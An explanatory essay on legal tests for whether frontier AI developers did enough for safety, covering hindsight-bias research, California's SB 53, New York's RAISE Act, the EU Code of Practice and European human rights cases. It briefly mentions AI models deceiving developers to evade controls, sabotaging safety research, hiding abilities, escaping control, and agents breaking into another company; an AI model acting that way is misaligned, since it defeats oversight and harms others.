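# Judging whether AI developers did enough for safety when resources are limited

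## What does it mean to ask whether a developer did enough?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can cause harm. A model might help an attacker break into a network, or it might damage other people's systems while carrying out an innocent task. Developers try to reduce these risks by testing models for dangerous abilities before release, training them to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse and guarding the models against theft. These measures all take resources, and none of them eliminates the risk.

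A developer can always do more for safety. It can run another month of tests, hire ten more researchers or hold a model back for a year. An unlimited duty to protect the public would forbid releasing anything, so the duty needs a stopping point, and a regulator, a judge, a jury or the developer itself must decide whether the developer reached it. Courts and safety regulators have long faced this problem with police forces, hospitals, factories and railways, and they have developed tests for judging when enough has been done. Those tests rest on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

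### What safety costs a developer

Safety investment is what a developer gives up to reduce risk, mainly money, computing power, staff and time. Money spent on outside testers, security and salaries could instead buy data centres or advertising. Computing power comes from the specialised chips that train and run models. Safety researchers need these chips to probe a finished model, train experimental versions of it and run automatic monitors that check its behaviour, which leaves less chip time for training the next model or serving paying customers. Safety work also competes for staff, since an engineer who can find out why a model fails can usually also make it more capable.

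Time is the least visible of the four. A delay for further testing may not appear in any safety budget, but it can set a developer back more than all the budgeted items, because a rival may release first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, worry that some companies will not invest the time and resources needed for their safety practices to keep up with rapidly advancing capabilities. They add that irresponsible practice at one company can spread, because it weakens the others' incentives to take care. The time and money a developer says it can spare therefore depend partly on what its competitors are doing.

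Spending is also only an input, so the amount spent is relevant to whether a developer did enough but cannot settle the question. A developer could spend heavily on tests that miss the danger, while a cheap change, such as disconnecting a test machine from the internet, might remove most of it.

### Duties to act and duties to succeed

A negative duty forbids harming people, and a positive duty requires acting to protect them. A stranger walking past a swimming pool has a negative duty not to push anyone in. The lifeguard has that duty too, but also has a positive duty to rescue a drowning swimmer. *Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Akandji-Kombe, 2007) illustrates the difference with a man who is beaten to death at a demonstration. If police officers beat him while dispersing the crowd, the state has broken a negative duty. If counter-demonstrators beat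 him while the officers stand and watch, the state is responsible for his death only if it had a positive duty to protect him.

Scarcity matters mostly for positive duties. A person can obey any number of negative duties at once by doing nothing, but a lifeguard rescuing one swimmer cannot rescue another at the same time. A duty-holder (the person, company or government that owes the duty) can also break a positive duty despite taking some action. Akandji-Kombe explains that a state may intervene but omit necessary measures, which amounts to a "partial failure to act". Frontier developers will usually have taken some precautions, so the argument is about the ones they left out.

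He also warns that the boundary can blur, though it never quite disappears. A developer that releases a model without a safeguard has both acted, by releasing the model, and failed to act, by not building the safeguard. A critic can describe the decision either way.

Duties also differ in whether they require a particular result or only adequate effort. The contract principles of UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, illustrate this with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000. It has breached a duty of result, however hard it tried. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, which is a duty of conduct. It must advertise, visit customers and do whatever else a reasonable firm in its position would do, but a bad year does not by itself put it in breach.

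Whether someone owes a result or only their best efforts depends partly on how uncertain the task is. A seller who agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June is obliged to deliver it. If a space agency agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed, it owes only the diligence that the technology of the time allows. One contract can include both duties. A repair firm, for example, may owe best efforts on the repair as a whole and a definite result on replacing certain parts.

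Preventing the misuse of an AI model is a duty of conduct, like the satellite launch, because no known safeguard works every time. Publishing a test report before release, or notifying an authority of an incident within a fixed number of days, is more like the steel. A developer that misses one of these deadlines has failed, however hard it tried. Whether a developer did enough is therefore a real question only for duties of conduct, which cover most of the serious risks.

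Human rights law treats protection in the same way. *Mapping out due diligence in regional human rights law* (2024) says that a state's duties to protect people from one another require it to make the necessary efforts, not to guarantee success. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, described a duty to prevent harm as a duty to "employ all means reasonably available", with the effort varying according to each state's capabilities. UNIDROIT likewise expects more from a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise than from a less sophisticated one. A duty of conduct can therefore demand less of those with limited means and more of those with large means or rare skill.

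The institute calls a duty of result the more onerous kind, but the court would not accept that either kind is inherently more onerous, and observed that some duties have features of both. The court's view seems better for dangerous technology, because using every reasonable means against a grave risk may be far harder than delivering steel on time.

A duty of conduct also separates blame from luck. A developer that tested nothing has breached its duty even if no accident followed, whereas an accident doesn't put a developer in breach if it took proper care.

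### Judging before an accident and after it

A regulator who reviews a model before release must work from forecasts, while a court that hears a claim afterwards knows what happened and has to set that knowledge aside. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) points out that the law in many countries requires courts to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time.

People are bad at judging a past decision without being influenced by how it turned out. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator there through the winter, to raise the bridge if ice and debris jammed underneath, would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so all participants were told that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was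 above 10%. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 participants heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, and 29 of them (57%) found that the city should have hired one.

About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning had no measurable effect. Of the 25 people who heard it, 14 held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who didn't hear it. The participants were students deciding alone. The trial version also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that this omission may have widened the gap.

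Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges. Judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often than judges who did not know it.

Some methods partly reduce hindsight bias in judgments of negligence. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Participants thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, when a flood killed a worker and his two children than when the season stayed dry. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome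 reduced the bias somewhat, as did asking them to consider other outcomes. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been before it happened worked best.

That remedy needs a number, which is often missing for frontier AI. Nobody has a record for a new kind of model comparable to the sixty years of river levels that the meteorologist in the drawbridge story had. The nearest substitute is probably what the developer wrote down at the time about its test results, its forecasts, and which precautions it rejected and why.

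However, defendants cannot always blame hindsight for a verdict against them. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment shows that knowing the outcome changes the verdict, but not which group judged the flood risk correctly. They acknowledge that the people who didn't know the outcome may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate a disaster that has not yet happened. A developer eager to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

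Judging beforehand avoids the bias, and it has another advantage when the possible harm is very large. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that the threat of damages cannot give a company a proper incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, because it could not pay the full amount. They favour rules that apply before harm occurs, with lawsuits as a supplement.

### Three questions inside one verdict

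Suppose a swimmer nearly drowns at a public pool, and the family says only one lifeguard was on duty. The standard of care is the level of effort that the duty demands, which here includes how many lifeguards a reasonable operator should have had there that morning. If the rota is missing and witnesses disagree about whether a second lifeguard was present, the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. If the manager instead admits there was one lifeguard but says that, in her experience, one is plenty for a quiet weekday, the judge has to decide how much deference to give her opinion. Deference is the weight that a court or regulator gives to the duty-holder's own judgement.

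The answers can vary independently. One court might set a demanding standard, make the victim prove every element, and give the manager's opinion no special weight. Another might set a modest standard and make the operator prove that it met that standard. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, treats the burden of proof, reasonableness and the room left to national authorities under separate headings. In an earlier article (abstract on the website Private Law Theory), she argues that the common law of negligence draws several such distinctions more clearly than human rights law does, including the one between having a duty and breaching it.

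Running the questions together can hide what a judge has decided and what the judge has left out. A judge who says "the company's engineers thought the model was safe, and nobody has shown otherwise" has deferred to the engineers and put the burden of proof on the victim, without saying how much care the company owed. For an AI developer, the burden of proof may matter as much as the standard of care, because the company holds most of the evidence, including the test results, the internal warnings, and the record of who asked for more time and who refused.

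Courts can also defer to different degrees. A court can decide for itself which precaution was best, or it can carry out a reasonableness review, which checks only that the chosen measures were among those a reasonable duty-holder could adopt. The European Court of Human Rights calls the room it leaves to national authorities the margin of appreciation. It has to balance this restraint against its task of making states comply. Völkerrechtsblog's *Positive Obligations, Deference and Subsidiarity* finds the same tension in the other regional human rights systems.

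### Three families of tests

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, many of them about a failure to protect someone from a third party, an accident or a dangerous activity. The judges ask whether the authorities took reasonable and suitable protective measures. The complainant ordinarily has to prove that they did not, although the Court may expect the government to explain events that only its own officials know about. Governments often reply that they had too little money or too few officers. The Court tries not to impose what Akandji-Kombe quotes as an "impossible or disproportionate burden", and gives states more discretion over duties to act than over duties to refrain from acting. Human rights courts do not hear claims against companies, so their reasoning can be applied to AI developers only by analogy.

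Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators commonly call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Inspectors and courts ask whether the employer kept reducing the risk until any further reduction would have cost grossly more than it was worth. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Exposing people to a risk can be an offence even if nobody is injured.

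Negligence is the area of private law that lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Judges and juries ask whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person in its position would have, and the injured person must prove that it did not. In the American version that Kamin and Rachlinski describe, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage. A careless developer whose model has harmed nobody therefore faces no negligence claim. For some activities, such as storing explosives in a town, the law instead imposes strict liability, which makes the defendant pay for the harm even if it took every proper precaution, so the court does not need to ask whether it did enough.

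Negligence law imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, so it covers frontier developers by default, whatever newer statutes may require of them. How it will work in practice is less clear. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. They also expected causation to be hard to prove. For example, if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

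## What does the law now require of frontier developers?

California, New York and the European Union have each written rules specifically for frontier developers, on top of the general law of negligence. Most of these rules require a developer to disclose information and keep its own promises. A developer can do both and still take too little care, because neither duty specifies how safe its models must be. Only the European rules come close to an outside safety standard, and even they let the developer make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable.

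The table gives the scope and deadlines of each set of rules. "Operations" are the individual calculations used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations |
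| Who owes the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every provider of such a model, with simpler paperwork for small firms |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
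| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

### Safety frameworks

All three sets of rules rely on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it applies at each level of risk. Typically the company defines several levels of a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, listed the frameworks of five companies in November 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

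METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for companies that want to write a safety policy. It has sections on how the company will identify and analyse risks and decide whether they are acceptable, when it expects its models to reach higher tiers, and which safety and security measures it will use. The big developers first adopted such policies voluntarily, and California then gave them legal force.

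### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the protection of unreleased models against theft.

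The word "approaches" does not require any particular level of effort. A company could choose a high threshold or a weak safeguard and still comply, as long as it described the choice honestly and stuck to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written for legislators, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

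The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework duty therefore doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a fraud that ruins one family.

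The statute uses the language of negligence only in its opening findings, where the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why legislators acted, and failing to take due care is not itself a ground for a penalty. The Attorney General, the only person who can sue under these provisions, may seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

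The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This reasonableness test applies to what the company said about its safety work, not to the work itself.

The reporting duty is also narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. One kind of incident qualifies even if no one is hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

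Legislators considered stronger versions of the law. Late changes listed by the committee include dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a different bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on large developers (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

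The law requires developers to keep the promises in their frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, because a more precise and ambitious framework is easier to break. A developer can also change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Publication lets customers, journalists and rivals compare companies' commitments, which may push standards up.

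SB 53 also produces evidence that others could use to judge whether a developer did enough. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. It leaves duties under other laws intact, so a victim can still bring a negligence claim.

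### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

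OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

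Neither side has conclusive evidence. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, which casts doubt on the company's conclusion without disproving it. The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That criticism seems fair, because a clarification published alongside the model is weak evidence of what the framework meant beforehand. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

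OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. Whether OpenAI broke it depends on whose reading is correct, not on how much GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards. If OpenAI had written the autonomy condition clearly into the framework from the start, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about, but the model would have been just as dangerous. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, made a similar point about the law when he said it requires developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

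If the case reached court, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove the violation, which could greatly help a company whose promise depends on an ability that nobody can measure well. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, alleging inadequate safeguards.

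### New York's abandoned standard

New York's legislature tried to set a standard that developers did not write themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The bill would also have required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. A court could have found a developer in breach even if it had fully followed its own safety plan, and could have imposed a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation.

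Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company facing a $30 million penalty has a legitimate interest in knowing beforehand what counts as unreasonable, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk from a new model. But the same objection would apply to the negligence standard, which is equally general and which courts apply to new technologies without waiting for a detailed rulebook.

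Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the ban on unreasonable risk and largely copies California's law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. This requires a fuller description than California's "approaches", but does not require safer models. "Due care" again appears only in the findings. The maximum penalty falls to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

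New York goes further than California on supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect a disclosure statement from each large developer every two years and charge the developers for the cost of running the scheme. The office can also write rules to implement the Act, explicitly including further requirements to report or publish information. It could therefore require developers to disclose much more about their safety work, but it probably can't set a minimum level of safety.

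### The missing federal law

The United States had no federal law of this kind when Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (March 2026) described the two state laws. In October Anthropic was still circulating a draft federal bill that would override, or preempt, some state laws. Preemption is the main legal threat to the state rules, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

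Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions that President Trump has also issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law, although the agencies can challenge one in court. If Congress replaced the state rules with a federal duty of reasonable care, developers would have to do more than either state now requires. If it overrode the rules without replacing them, developers would be left with negligence law and their own promises.

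### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Following its own plan is not enough for a provider to meet these duties, but the words "mitigate" and "adequate" leave much open to interpretation.

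The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may influence expectations elsewhere.

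A company that signs must set its own criteria for acceptable risk before judging a model against them. For each serious risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. A tier for cyberattacks, for example, might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. The company then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and users can find ways round safeguards.

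If the risk fails these criteria, the developer must take whatever steps are necessary, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. The Code gives no figure for how many expected deaths or how much damage would be too much, so each developer sets its own limit.

The developer does not have complete discretion, however. The Code requires tests that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a better method invented at one company can raise the standard for the others. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. The industry's views still matter, because "best practice" means the methods that providers accept as best. If every provider neglected the same precaution, they could all still be following best practice, but they might fail the requirement that safeguards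 be suitable and necessary.

By the time it releases a model, a company must normally give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what would undermine that justification. A later court could use this report to guard against hindsight bias. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the Commission can still decide that a developer's criteria were too lax. The Code doesn't settle how much deference the Commission should give those criteria.

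The Code also deals directly with safety investment, which the two American statutes do not. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company's top management to oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power go to the people responsible for managing risk. These amounts must be "appropriate for the systemic risks" from the company's models. The Code sets no sum or share of the budget, and it ties the amount to the danger, not to the company's wealth or its rivals' spending. A developer could therefore argue that a low-risk model needs little testing, but it would struggle to use a chip shortage to justify light testing of a dangerous one.

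Smaller companies get some relief, mostly in paperwork and organisation. For instance, they may submit less detailed reports and put one board member in charge of risk oversight where a larger company would need a committee. But they are still barred from going ahead with an unacceptable risk, so a company that cannot afford to make its model acceptably safe must restrict it or keep it off the market.

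The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Using these powers well takes expert staff, and regulators have limited resources too. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting warned in July 2025 that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

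## How do human rights courts decide whether a state did enough to protect life?

The new AI laws mostly let developers decide how much safety is enough, but European governments have less freedom when lives are at stake. The European Court of Human Rights can rule that a police force, a city council or a ministry did too little to protect someone, even if its officials meant no harm and somebody else created the danger. The Court relies mainly on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. Article 2 forbids the state to kill people unlawfully, and the Court has held that it also imposes a positive duty to take "appropriate steps" to protect them.

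This duty has two parts. Governments must always maintain and enforce suitable laws, including a criminal law that deters murder and safety rules for dangerous industries. In some situations they must also take practical steps to protect particular people, such as guarding a witness or evacuating a street, which the Court calls operational measures. Scarce resources limit these measures, because a police force cannot guard everyone who has received a threat.

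### The Osman test

The leading judgment on operational measures is the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him money and changed his own name to include "Osman". The headmaster met the police about him five times in the spring of 1987. Between May and November, someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, smashed their car's windscreen and jammed their front-door lock with glue. In December, Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying a friend of Ahmet's, and he told the van's driver that he himself would be "doing life" in a few months. Officers went to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was out. They listed him as wanted on the national police computer but did little else to find him.

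On 7 March 1988, Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father dead and seriously wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the home of the school's deputy head, where he wounded the deputy head and killed his son. He told the officers who arrested him that he had given them "all the warning signs".

Ahmet and his mother complained that the police had failed to protect the family. The British government accepted that Article 2 could require the police to protect someone from a private killer, but argued that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard of that duty should count as a breach. The Court rejected this standard as too rigid. It held that a claimant must establish four things:

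1. The authorities knew about the danger, or ought to have known about it at the time.
2. The danger was a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people.
3. The authorities failed to take measures that were within their powers.
4. Those measures, "judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk".

The Court also said that judges must not interpret the duty in a way that places an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who have to make choices about "priorities and resources" and cannot always predict what people will do. Suppose sixty families have received threats and a police chief has enough officers to guard ten. The chief doesn't breach Article 2 merely by leaving unguarded a family that the officers could have guarded, but does need a reasonable way of choosing which families to guard.

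The Osmans lost at the first two steps. The Court found no point when the police knew, or should have known, that the family's lives were in real and immediate danger. In the spring of 1987 nobody had suggested that Ahmet might be killed, so the police could reasonably leave the matter to the school. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times without finding him mentally ill. None of the vandalism threatened anyone's life, and the police had no evidence of who was responsible. The judges found Paget-Lewis's remarks too cryptic to count as threats against the Osmans, and thought he was more likely referring to the deputy head.

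The Court also doubted that the measures the family proposed, such as searching Paget-Lewis's home or detaining him in a psychiatric hospital, would have stopped him. The police must respect the rights of suspects as well as protect victims. The Court would not criticise officers for presuming Paget-Lewis innocent when they reasonably believed they lacked the grounds to use their powers.

The Court mostly considered the incidents one at a time. They look more alarming as a series, although hindsight makes the pattern easier to see. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before the Court did, had also rejected the Article 2 claim, but only by ten votes to seven. The Court ruled for the family only on a separate issue, the English courts' refusal to hear their negligence claim against the police.

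### What should the authorities have known?

A written warning makes the first step much easier to prove. The European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a hillside in Istanbul where the city had dumped household waste since the early 1970s and slums had grown up beside the tip. In May 1991, experts appointed by a local court reported that the waste was giving off methane, that the tip had no safeguards against an explosion, and that people were living fifty metres away. The councils that used the tip received the report within three weeks. Three of them asked the local court to set the report aside, then let the proceedings lapse. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried the huts below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

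The Court found it impossible that the responsible departments had not known of the danger. It also treated the danger as immediate, although almost two years had passed between the report and the explosion. The judges reasoned that the risk had existed before the experts described it and could only have grown while the tip operated in the same way. It was enough for the Court that the people living near the tip were at risk, and it did not require anyone to have known which huts the refuse would bury.

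Cases without a written warning are harder, because the phrase "ought to have known" is ambiguous. According to Stoyanova, it can refer to what officials should have concluded from the information they already had, what they would have learned from the inquiries they were supposed to make, or anything they could have learned from the science of the time. The first meaning demands the least of governments and the last probably demands the most. She thinks the Court has not clearly separated the three.

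She argues more broadly that nobody can apply the phrase without deciding how much a government should spend on looking for danger. Inspecting factories, commissioning studies and following up complaints all take staff and money. A judge who says that officials ought to have known about a gas leak is also saying that they could reasonably have been expected to pay for an inspection. Limited resources can therefore help a government's defence twice, first by limiting what it should have found out and then by limiting what it should have done. But if courts considered only what officials actually knew, a government could use its failure to look for danger as an excuse.

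The European Court of Human Rights addressed that danger in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). On 22 May 2012, Senay Kurt told the Austrian police that her husband had choked and raped her three days earlier. She said he had threatened every day since March to kill her, and to kill their children in front of her. The police photographed her injuries and found that he had no registered gun. They questioned him, took his keys, and banned him from the family home and her parents' home for two weeks. A prosecutor opened a criminal case but did not detain him. The ban did not cover the children's school. On 25 May he went there, told a teacher that he wanted to give his son some money, and shot the boy in the basement.

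The Court held that authorities who receive a report of domestic violence must respond immediately and carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk to life. They must form their own view of the danger, because a frightened victim may misjudge it. They must also consider the risk to children, whom violent men may kill as "the ultimate form of punishment against their partner", in the words of a summary of the judgment on the legal research site Lexploria. Protective measures must be adequate and proportionate to the risk the assessment reveals. A commentary on Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the Court, describes *Kurt* as giving concrete form to a principle from earlier cases. So in domestic violence cases, authorities "ought to have known" what a proper assessment would have uncovered, as well as what was already in the file.

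5 Essex's *Kurt v Austria* reports that Austria nevertheless won, by ten votes to seven. The majority decided that the authorities had shown special diligence and could not have discerned a real and immediate risk that the boy would be murdered. The majority seems to have applied the new duty leniently. The police had drawn up a list of danger signs, including escalating violence and the husband's tendency to play it down, but never sent it to the prosecutor who was deciding whether to detain him. The government's best argument was that all the reported violence had happened at home and that the husband had obeyed a similar ban in 2010.

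### How much must a government do?

Turkey argued that Istanbul was already investing heavily in its waste problem, and that demolishing the slums at once would have been inhumane. Both arguments had some merit. The city had commissioned designs for modern waste sites, and the project was due to finish in 1993. The judges agreed that it was not their job to choose the best policy for Istanbul. They repeated the warning against placing impossible or disproportionate burdens on governments, and accepted that governments have a wide margin of appreciation on difficult social and technical questions.

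Turkey still lost, because its ambitious plan for the future did not excuse its failure to take a much smaller precaution in the meantime. The Court found that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective "without diverting the State's resources to an excessive degree". The judges gave no cost estimate, but they noted that such a system would have complied with Turkish regulations and general practice, which made it hard for the government to call it extravagant. The case also did not force them to choose between two groups of needy people, as many disputes over welfare spending do.

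The authorities had not shown that they told residents about the methane, and the Court said that even full information would not have absolved them without more practical measures. The Court also refused to blame the victims for living there illegally, since the authorities had tolerated the huts for years, taxed the residents and charged them for public services.

Russia did even less in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008. Mudslides occurred almost every year near Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, and occasionally hit the town. In August 1999 a mudslide seriously damaged the dam that protected it. A state monitoring agency called for repairs and a warning system. In January 2000 it told the regional prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not look feasible at that stage, and asked for money to set up observation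 posts in the mountains so that residents could at least be warned in time to escape. In March the head of the district warned of possible "record losses", and on 7 July the agency repeated its request. The mudslides began eleven days later, with no posts in place, and the official death toll was eight.

A district finance office later reported that its budget had contained no money to repair the dam. The Russian government did not tell the Court why nobody had provided the money. The judges concluded that the officials responsible for the budget had not properly considered the requests. They also noted that funds for rebuilding the defences became available in 2001, after people had died.

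Governments can usually choose how to protect people, so the Court asked whether Russia had tried an alternative to repairing the dam, such as moving homes out of the mud's path. But the authorities "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the day of the disaster. Russia therefore could not rely on the margin of appreciation, which can protect a government that chose one reasonable precaution over another.

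### Natural and man-made dangers

In *Budayeva* the Court also said that governments deserve more latitude in weather emergencies than in dangerous human activities, because the weather is beyond human control. A city can decide whether to open a rubbish tip, where to put it and how to run it. In *Öneryıldız*, the judges thought that the authorities had a particular duty to act because they had created the risk themselves by setting up the tip and authorising its operation.

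Russia lost even under this more lenient approach. The Court said that a government's duties depend on where a threat comes from and how far anyone can reduce it. They apply especially to a clearly identifiable hazard that keeps returning to a place where people live. The mudslides at Tyrnauz fitted that description, and a lookout with a radio would have been useful even if nobody could stop the mud.

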